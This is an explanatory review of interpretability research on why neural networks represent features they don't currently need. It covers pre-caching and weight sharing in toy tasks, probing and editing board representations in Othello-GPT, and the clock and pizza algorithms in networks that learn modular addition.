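Majority is different because one attention head can count the raw tokens and find the most common one. From the tenth position on, this helps with the next prediction, so a myopic network can learn it. With shared weights, the same head also computes a running majority at the first nine positions, although no position needs those early results.

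#### How far the comparison isolates the causes

Majority gives the cleaner comparison because accuracy is between 96% and 100% in every cell. In Conditioned Majority, the myopic networks failed to learn the task, so their weaker features may partly reflect worse learning in general.

Using separate weights removes circuit sharing, but it also doubles the number of weights in the layers and lets the early positions specialise. Either change could help explain why these networks gave better probe results on Conditioned Majority. A comparison with a larger network that still shares its weights would help rule out the extra weights as a cause.

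### Adding up influence over training

Removing a route shows what training produces without it, but not how much the route contributes to a normal run, because another route may take over once it is gone. Rofin and colleagues therefore also measured each route's contribution within a normal run.

They first train a network to the end and fit a probe, whose direction defines the feature. Projecting the residual stream onto this direction gives the feature's reading for any input. They then train the network again, with the same starting weights and the same order of data, and at each step compute the mismatch

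R = ½ × (current reading − final reading)²

The influence of each part of the gradient is the rate at which a training step along that part reduces R. It equals the inner product of ∇R with that part. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the sum of all three parts' influences over training, multiplied by the step size, approximately equals the initial mismatch. The second run is necessary because the final reading and the probe's direction are unknown until the first run ends.

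In the two-position network, h₁ goes from 1 to 1.6, so the initial mismatch is ½ × 0.6², or 0.18. If the steps are very small, the totals are

| Part of the gradient | Total influence on h₁ |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.018 |
| Pre-cached | 0.066 |
| Shared | 0.132 |
| Sum | 0.180 |

The direct part is negative because the first position's own loss pulls h₁ back towards 1 once it has risen. Pre-caching accounts for over a third of the total. But h₁ reaches 1.57 even without pre-caching, so a large influence doesn't mean the feature would otherwise have been missing.

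Real training usually uses Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight. The rescaling depends on the whole gradient, so applying Adam to each part separately would give three steps that don't add up to the real one. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average for each part but apply the same rescaling to all three, so the three steps add up exactly to the real one.

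For Majority, the influence on the feature at the early positions was mostly shared, but this reversed at the tenth position, where the feature first helps with the next prediction. For Conditioned Majority, pre-caching produced the feature in the networks with separate weights, as expected, but the fully normal networks showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that these networks learned a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut, because gradients from the second half of the sequence also changed the weights used in the first half.

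That may be why separate weights gave better probe results on this task. If so, weight sharing can interfere with a feature that later positions need, as well as spread a feature that they don't need.

### Unused at one position, used at another

An ablation can miss pre-caching if the experimenter checks only the prediction at the ablated position. In the sine task, deleting sin(10xₙ) after the first layer should leave the answer at position n unchanged but spoil some of the next ten answers. To call the feature unused, an experimenter would have to check all ten on sequences where the switch is on. At p = 0.01, a small test set could easily contain too few such sequences.

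Rofin and colleagues propose a ratio that compares the two kinds of effect:

Q = total change in predictions at later positions / change in the prediction at the ablated position

Each change is measured by the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A high Q suggests that a feature mainly serves later positions. Under some simplifying assumptions, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence for small changes around the trained network. Computing Q requires no retraining, so it can be used on large language models, but it does not show what happened during training.

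Q also doesn't measure circuit sharing. If a feature affects no prediction at any position, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so Q is undefined. The early majority counts may be such features, but nobody deleted them, so the trained networks may use them even though the task can be solved without them.

The old coin outcome in the forum experiment is a better candidate for a feature that is present but unused, since deleting it did no harm. Circuit sharing can explain why it remained, but pre-caching cannot, because no later prediction could benefit from it. If the coin always stopped mattering at the same position, training a model with separate weights before and after that position would test the circuit-sharing explanation. It predicts that the outcome should then be harder to decode at the later positions, unless the outcome remains only because nothing removes it.

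Either route could explain the belief states that Shai and colleagues found. When a distinction does not matter yet, a later position could use a stored copy of it. Shared weights could also produce the distinction, because it matters immediately at other points in the sequence. The probe results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the crossed design could.

A network may never learn a feature even when training rewards it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, 2026) trained transformers on a small route-finding task. Two paths of five nodes leave a starting point, and the network has to write out the one that leads to a given target. Only the first step requires a choice, since every later node has a single way forward. Networks trained to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing between the two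 paths, however much data they had.

When the networks also had to predict the token after next during training, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Next-token training already rewarded knowing which path leads to the target, because that knowledge helps with the first step under either objective. Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer and concluded that the next-token loss mixes up the signals to its two layers, so neither learns its part. With the extra prediction, the first layer gets a separate signal and learns to find the target, and the second layer can then trace the path backwards from there.

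## Board games: which squares a move predictor represents and uses

In the toy tasks above, the network needed a feature at only some positions in a sequence. A board game has dozens of such features. A network that reads the moves of a game and predicts the next legal move could track every square, although only some squares affect which moves are legal at any given moment. Most of this research uses Othello, because a short program can compute the board from the moves and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

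### A disc whose colour makes no difference

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in an unbroken line (along a row, column or diagonal) between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

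This example uses only the first five squares of the top row, starting from the corner. It is black's turn. In the table, B is a black disc, W is a white disc and a dot is an empty square.

| Row | Squares changed | Can black play on square 4? | Can white then play on square 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B B W · · | none | yes | no |
| W B W · · | 1 | yes | yes |
| B W W · · | 2 | yes | no |
| B B B · · | 3 | no | |
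| W W W · · | 1 and 2 | no | |

In the first row, black can play on square 4 because that traps the white disc on square 3 against the black disc on square 2. The colour of the disc on square 1 doesn't affect this, so it isn't needed to predict black's move. But it matters one move later, when a white disc on square 1 would let white trap three black discs.

Rofin and colleagues define a square as needed in a given position if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and unneeded otherwise. By this test square 2 is unneeded as well, because if its disc were white, black would still trap the discs on squares 2 and 3 against the corner. Yet black's move becomes illegal if squares 1 and 2 are both white. Changing one square at a time can miss this joint dependence, just as ablating only one of two identical units can.

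Unneeded squares help show how much of the board a network represents. The colour of a disc on an unneeded square does not affect the legal moves, so it meets Li and colleagues' condition that the output must not reveal the variable. A network that represents this colour represents more of the board than it needs for its current answer.

### Finding the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, and nothing in the input describes the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games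 cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training set excluded every game that began with one particular opening move.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong at the best layer in each case. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
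|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Even an untrained network carries some information about which squares the players have used. The larger probe might also have computed the board from the moves by itself, a risk Hewitt and Liang demonstrated with random tags. But the same kind of probe got 25% of squares wrong on the untrained network, so most of its success on the trained network depends on what training added.

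The linear probe's poor results suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the results depended on the choice of labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for the old labels. The new labels suit the rules, which are the same for both players. The earlier probe failed because a disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move, and no weighted sum of the two variables can recover this exclusive-or.

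Their untrained baseline is hard to interpret because its accuracy of 34% to 37% is worse than always guessing "empty". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline, the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, which can be filled in from a list of who played where. On Othello-GPT, a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 0.99, achieving 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline. The probe's success therefore depends on information about which discs the players have flipped, which has to be calculated.

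### Editing the board inside the network

All the evidence so far comes from probes. To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed that representation during a run. They picked a square and a new state for it, then kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board.

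The test compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's highest-scoring moves. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the network's top eight were used. Each illegal move in the top eight counted as one error, and so did each legal move missing from it. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a simpler edit, adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer. The table shows the average number of errors per case. The "no edit" column gives the errors when the network's ordinary predictions are compared with the legal moves on the changed board.

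| Study | Change to one square | No edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | new state, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | new state, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | colour reversed | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The two sets always have the same size, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of cases had any error.

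This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, because the predictions changed as the rules require. An edit can also change the predictions by activating a normally inactive pathway, as Liu and Chen showed. But that pathway would have to produce the legal moves for a thousand different boards, so it would need to contain much of Othello's rules.

A successful edit is weaker evidence about exactly which direction carries the information. *MetaOthello* (2026) examines transformers trained on games played under two versions of the rules. The board representations for the two versions differed considerably for some squares and layers, but edits based on the other version's representation influenced predictions for ordinary Othello about as well as edits based on its own.

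Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting it reduced the average errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network seems to use this variable too, though the edit was less precise. They had not expected to find it, because tracking flips is the natural method for a program that updates the board after every move, and a transformer has too few layers to make 60 updates in a row.

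#### Does the network use unneeded squares?

A perfect move predictor's output should not change when an experimenter reverses its representation of a square that the prediction does not need. The averages above do not separate needed squares from unneeded ones. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who edited the network's representation of each square in turn and mapped how much the probability of its top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal had larger effects than almost all the others. Probes can decode the colours of the discs on those other squares, but the network seems to make little use of them when predicting that move. However, the published maps are only examples, and the small effects may not be zero.

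In the championship network, many squares with no bearing on legality also had large effects. This makes sense because strong players choose among the legal moves for strategic reasons, which can depend heavily on discs that don't affect legality. The architecture was the same, so the difference comes from the data. Strategy may not be the whole explanation, because the championship set was also more than 100 times smaller, and that network's top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time.

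These experiments edit the activations at the latest move and measure only the prediction made there. In the row above, editing the stored colour of square 1 at black's turn should not affect the prediction for black's move, but it might affect the later prediction for white's. Measuring that later prediction would show whether the network uses the stored colour or recomputes it from the moves.

### Where in the network the board matters

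Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. They replaced the activations for one board with activations for another and measured how closely the new scores for all moves matched those for the intended board. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two of the eight layers had no apparent effect, although probes were nearly as accurate there as in any layer. The board is therefore decodable but unused at the end of the network, much like the current sine after the second layer of Wu and colleagues' networks.

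They also varied the number of layers while keeping the task fixed. A network with one layer and one attention head still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes decoded the board from its single layer about as accurately as from the first layer of deeper networks (about 91% in the eight-layer network). But editing this board representation did not change the one-layer network's predictions as intended, while a four-layer network with one head responded to edits much like the eight-layer one. Depth thus seems to affect whether a network uses the board representation more than it affects whether the first layer contains one.

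Part of this result has a simpler explanation. In a one-layer network, only the final matrix that produces the scores comes after the layer. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, which that matrix cannot compute from their separate colours. An edit made after the layer therefore cannot show whether the network used the board inside the layer, between attention and the MLP. The deeper networks were also better at the task, so the comparison does not control for performance.

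The complete board can also appear too late in a deep network to explain its predictions. If it first appears in layer 7, it cannot have produced correct predictions in layer 6. For each move, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer where their probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest layer from which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about halfway through the game, the legal predictions sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end.

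Even so, Nanda and colleagues found that their edits worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves. Near the end, few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a shortcut that checks an empty square's immediate neighbours might often be enough. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits worked less well late in the game. The results may differ because Nanda and colleagues edited several layers, which gives the network less chance to restore the original board.

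### Generalising by legal moves

A network might use the board to predict moves and still not rely on it when learning something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this reliance. They trained five architectures on Othello games: a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2. Each model's top prediction was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time.

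Vafa and colleagues then gave every board in a small collection a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled move sequences. They did this for 100 different labellings and compared the networks' answers on other sequences. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board through different move orders. Across many labellings, its answers for two different boards should be unrelated. Each ability was scored so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. They also split the second score by whether the two different boards had the same legal moves.

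| Architecture | Same board treated alike, no Othello training | Same board treated alike, trained | Different boards told apart, same legal moves | Different boards told apart, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

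The last two columns are for networks trained on Othello. All five architectures were worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves than boards with different ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to generalise by "next-token partitions", groups of boards that allow the same next moves. In the row example, changing square 3 moves the board to another group, but changing square 1 does not.

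The gap ranges from 0.09 for the LSTM to 0.28 for the RNN, both recurrent networks, so its size does not separate recurrent networks from transformers. It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from learning to predict moves, because no such split is reported for untrained networks. Boards with the same legal moves may resemble each other more, so any network might confuse them. The test boards all came from openings of up to ten moves, which leaves out the crowded boards of the middle game.

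Move prediction made all the networks except the transformer more consistent overall across sequences that reach the same board. But it reduced the overall score for telling different boards apart in every architecture, including from 0.84 to 0.62 in the transformer. An untrained network can do well on that score by giving almost unrelated answers to different sequences, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a network lost information about the board.

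In another test they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted board often had mistakes but allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. This is compatible with the probes' 99.6% accuracy, which is for single squares. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the whole board would be right only 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%, of the time. The errors in the predicted boards seem to fall disproportionately on squares that don't affect the next move.

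#### Is the board a world model?

Vafa and colleagues take these results as evidence that the networks had not learned the board as a model of the game, but their own transfer tests complicate this conclusion. They fine-tuned the networks to answer new questions, such as whether black or white has more discs, which depends on the whole board. Pretraining on moves raised accuracy on this question from 75% to 96% for the transformer and from 82% to 97% for Mamba-2, but only from 76% to 79% for the RNN. So for most of the architectures, learning to predict moves left something that helped with questions about both needed and unneeded squares.

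Much of the dispute comes from using "world model" for two different claims. The first is that an internal board drives the network's predictions, which the edits support well for transformers with several layers. The second is that the network will generalise according to the board when it learns a new task from a few examples, which the fine-tuning results count against. The first claim can be true of a network even if the second is false. Fine-tuning on 100 examples might favour the legal moves over the full board, much as new classifiers favoured the easier feature in Lampinen, Chan and Hermann's networks.

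The first claim can also be true even if the board does not explain everything the network does. In their later paper on the meaning of "world model", Li and colleagues accept that a network may combine an internal model with brittle shortcuts, and cite Othello as an example. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that goes further, describing Othello-GPT's calculations as a "bag of heuristics".

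### Why unneeded squares appear at all

Neither the edits nor the fine-tuning tests explain why a network learns information about unneeded squares during training. Rofin and colleagues applied their method of dividing the training signal to Othello. They trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games and fitted linear probes to its activations. At every layer, the probes did better on needed squares than on unneeded ones, and the gap grew with depth.

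They then used the method from the previous section to measure how much the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient each contributed to the representation of the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the gradient | Needed squares | Unneeded squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
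| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helped build the representation of needed squares, but its effect on unneeded ones was indistinguishable from zero. This is expected, because representing a colour that doesn't affect the current prediction does nothing to improve that prediction. The shared part had a clearly positive effect for both groups. The effect of pre-caching was positive for unneeded squares but indistinguishable from zero for needed ones.

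The corner disc in the row example shows how this could happen. Predicting black's move does not require the disc's colour, but predicting white's next move does. If attention reads the colour from black's position, the resulting gradient belongs to the pre-cached part. Circuit sharing also applies, because the corner matters immediately in many other games, and the weights that learn to track it in those games also operate in this one.

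This account fits Vafa and colleagues' results. If the network represents needed squares more strongly, boards that differ only in unneeded squares will have more similar activations, so after fine-tuning on a few examples it could easily give them the same label. The account also explains why probes can still recover the unneeded squares. Rofin and colleagues did not test this link, which they could have done by changing how strongly the network represents unneeded squares and repeating the fine-tuning.

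The numbers cover only the 16 central squares and every fourth move. They come from a single training run, so they do not show how much the result varies between runs. The interval for the direct effect on unneeded squares is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. The measurements all concern how the representation forms. Rofin and colleagues did not edit the Othello network's activations, so the table does not show which squares the network uses.

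In Othello, they changed the training regime only by training myopically, which removes pre-caching. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network, but it also learned less stably and predicted legal moves less accurately, so some of the drop may reflect poorer learning in general. They did not report an Othello network with separate weights for early and late moves, so the crossed design they used for Majority is incomplete for Othello, and the evidence for circuit sharing rests on the gradient measurements.

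### Does another architecture find the same board?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board. Earlier training on text does not appear to be responsible. They ran every model with and without it, and on the full set of random games the error rate was below 0.1% in all 14 cases. With only 20,000 games, earlier training on text made six of the seven models worse at predicting moves. LLaMA-2's error rate, for example, was 35.4% without it and 41.5% with it.

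To compare what the models represent, the researchers took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, found the linear map that best aligned them, and measured how similar the aligned activations were. They used only models that had not been pretrained on text, so pretraining did not vary along with architecture. The similarities ranged from 73% to 97% on random games. However, model size varied greatly, from the smallest GPT-2 to models with seven billion parameters. The training method also varied. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, they describe training only small added components called adapters.

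A more basic problem is that two models can have similar activations without representing the board. Much of the similarity could arise because they read the same moves and learn to predict similar continuations. The aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of their top predictions on random games were illegal. Yuan and Søgaard did not probe individual squares, edit activations or report the similarity between untrained models. Hermann and Lampinen found that untrained models could be as similar to each other as trained ones. Yuan and Søgaard's results show that several kinds of transformer learn to predict legal moves, but they are much weaker evidence that these models share a representation of the board and no evidence that the models use one.

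Chess is a natural next test because its rules are more complicated. Toshniwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that transformers trained on chess moves learn to predict legal ones, but they did not examine how the networks represent the board. Li and colleagues took their approach from this work. Rofin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Karvonen among the evidence that transformers reconstruct the hidden state behind their data. They also cite work from the same year by Jenner and colleagues, who found signs of future moves inside a chess-playing network. Rofin and colleagues separated the squares a network needs from those it doesn't in Othello, but neither of these studies does so for chess, so chess does not yet help explain why a network keeps the squares it doesn't need.

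All the networks in the probing and editing experiments above are transformers. Vafa and colleagues studied RNN, LSTM and Mamba models, but they tested only how these models behave after fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have published probes or edits of a recurrent Othello model. Probing and editing these models would be informative because a transformer can attend to earlier moves when a disc's colour starts to matter, while a recurrent network has to carry that information forward. If recurrent networks of equal skill showed a smaller gap between needed and unneeded squares, that would be evidence that the gap in transformers depends partly on their access to earlier moves.

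## Modular arithmetic: same task, different internal features

Nobody can yet fully describe how Othello-GPT finds its moves. Addition modulo p is a much smaller task with several known solutions, so researchers can compare whole algorithms across networks that all give the right answers.

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 10 + 3 is 1. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and scores every possible answer c.

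### Adding by rotation

One solution places the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes turning. On the clock each step is 30°, which puts 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. A network can store each angle as a cosine and a sine, (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. If A and B are the two angles, then

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

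These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. For an answer c at angle C, the score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87. A second circle with steps of 150° widens this narrow margin, because the neighbours score −0.87 on it. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and the next-highest answer a total of 1. The first circle has frequency 1 because the numbers go round it once, and the second has frequency 5 because they go round it five times.

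When p is prime, any single frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, so no particular frequency is necessary, although a network that adds by rotation must use at least one.

### Grokking and the remains of memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

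The trained network adds numbers by representing them as rotations and combining those rotations. The vectors for the input numbers contain only six of the 56 possible frequencies at significant strength, and the later parts of the network appear to use five of those six. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting frequencies from the network.

| Deletion | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
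| Everything in the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Everything in the MLP's activations except ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) | 0.00000012 |
| Those ten directions | 5.27 |

If anything, the other components slightly hurt performance. The sixth frequency may be an unused representation, since it is present in the input vectors but has almost no weight in the step that produces the scores. But these deletions were all made at later stages, so they don't directly test whether it is unused.

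Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, also added by rotation, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. The networks used the same algorithm but carried it out with different features, as Hu and colleagues warned can happen.

#### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues also tested the network with two kinds of deletion at intervals throughout training. In the first, they kept only the five frequencies used by the final network, to measure how well rotation worked alone. In the second, they removed those five and tested the network on the training pairs, to measure how much it still relied on memory.

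For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and removing the five frequencies made no difference. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them raised the loss on the training pairs more and more, but the full network's loss on unseen pairs barely changed. In the last phase, which the paper calls cleanup, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply, the memorised components disappeared and the network began to generalise.

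So the general algorithm existed well before it showed in the network's test results. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised components as noise that interfered with this algorithm, and keeping only the five frequencies improved accuracy partway through training. By that stage the memorised components were becoming redundant on the training pairs but still made the network's answers to other pairs less accurate, so whether they count as unused depends on which inputs are considered.

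Weight decay probably causes the cleanup. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Once rotation gives the right answers, the weights that store memorised answers are no longer needed to keep the loss low, so they shrink towards zero. This fits Braun and colleagues' proof about small weights in linear networks.

Networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation never grokked. Since the architecture and data were the same, the difference must come from training. But the comparison doesn't show whether weight decay also removes the leftovers, because without it the general algorithm did not seem to form at all. Switching weight decay off at pass 9,400, after the algorithm had formed, would test this better.

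Three networks trained with dropout (half their MLP neurons switched off at random) instead of weight decay also grokked, and two of them reached a loss below 0.00000001 on unseen pairs. Yet their input vectors were spread over many more frequencies. On an index that is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a single one dominates, these two scored 0.25 and 0.26, while one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40% to 90% of the pairs scored between 0.62 and 0.80. The comparison is inexact because the amounts of training data differed. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks needed longer training and that dropout requires redundancy. The later layers of the two networks used only six or seven frequencies, so many of the others in the input vectors may be surplus.

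One could also try to prevent the leftovers through the architecture. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) does this by giving the network less freedom to memorise.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation algorithm the clock and describes an alternative, the pizza. The clock has to multiply a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies the contents of a position by a weight that also depends on the input. If the experimenter fixes the attention weights, the network can no longer multiply this way.

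The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies 0.26 from the centre, at an angle of 15°. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15°, but 0.97 from the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on a line 15° further round. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on. To treat the two halves of each line alike, it needs an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

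The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the answers are 6 and 8. An odd p has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite remain difficult. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

clock score = cos(A + B − C)

pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the algorithms apart with two measurements:

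- **Distance irrelevance** is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It should be low for a pizza, whose score depends heavily on a − b.
- **Gradient symmetricity** compares the effect on a score of small changes to the vector for a and to the vector for b. A pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the effects should be the same and the measure should be close to 100%.

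On addition modulo 59, a network with constant attention scored 0.17 and 99%, and an ordinary transformer scored 0.85 and 33%. The researchers then mixed the two designs:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

As α rose from 0 to 1, one-layer networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher α. Every network in the comparison was trained on the same task and got all the held-out pairs right, so differences in accuracy can't explain the switch. But the comparison includes only networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which were 34% of the successful one-layer networks and at most 12% of the successful deeper ones. Architecture didn't fully determine the outcome, because a very wide network with ordinary attention also came out as a pizza after several tries.

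The constant-attention network also had features it hardly needed. Its input vectors formed six circles. The three main circles gave 99.7% accuracy by themselves, while the three minor ones gave only 16.7%. Each minor circle doubles the angles of a main one, so two numbers 180° apart on the main circle share a point on the minor one. This helps with exactly the pairs that the main circle handles badly.

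These helpers seem to matter more early in training. After 600 passes, removing one from a similar network cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, while removing all three from the finished network lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that helpers develop because they correct the main circles' mistakes, and that weight decay later removes most of their influence but leaves them visible. The evidence is thin because it comes from two networks. If the conjecture is right, a feature can be present because it was useful earlier in training, and we could not learn that from the finished network or the task.

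### One algorithm or two?

Two replies in 2025 argued that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In this account, the neurons for each frequency respond to a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer.

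The number of frequencies this requires should grow only with the logarithm of p, and it did in clocks, pizzas and MLPs. But McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry out these steps, so their result doesn't rule out a real difference between clock and pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are equivalent. They examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons, one frequency at a time, in networks that included the clock published by Zhong and colleagues. In a clock, attention has already added the angles, so the pairs (a, b) should lie on a circle. In a pizza they should fill a disc, because the midpoints lie at every distance from the centre. Both kinds of network produced a disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. In hundreds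 of further networks, neurons under both kinds of attention responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, a pattern that was supposed to distinguish pizzas from clocks.

The evidence favours the reply on this question. If a published example of a clock contains the pizza's disc, attention probably isn't adding the angles by itself. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their two kinds of transformer with different learning rates and weight decay, but those differences can't explain the disc in a network they downloaded. The disc doesn't explain why the output scores of the two original networks depend so differently on a − b. Attention may change how the network finishes the calculation without giving it a separate algorithm.

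The way an MLP combines the vectors for a and b before the first layer has a clearer effect. Some MLPs add the vectors, and others place them side by side. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that this choice makes a radical difference. The reply found that adding the vectors produces the disc, while placing them side by side produces a four-dimensional shape, a torus, that records the position of each number separately.

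In this task, the architecture determines before training whether the network can represent one unneeded feature, the order of the two numbers. An MLP that adds the vectors receives the same input for 10 + 3 as for 3 + 10, so no probe of its activations could recover which number came first, while the torus still distinguishes the two cases.

### Periodic features outside modular addition

Circles also appear in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

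Researchers usually look for such features with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. The result depends on the order of the list. Networks that multiply modulo p had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use only a few if the numbers are listed as successive powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents, which it can do by rotation.

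Fu and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about these transforms. They looked for patterns that repeat along the number line in the vectors that language models use for the numbers 0 to 999. Spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in transformers, linear recurrent networks (a family that includes Mamba-2), LSTMs and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same spikes appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. But a linear probe could not recover the last digit from those counts or from the LSTM's vectors.

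#### Why a spike is not enough

An example with eight numbers, each represented by a one-dimensional vector, shows how this can happen. It tests whether a linear probe can tell the odd numbers from the even ones.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
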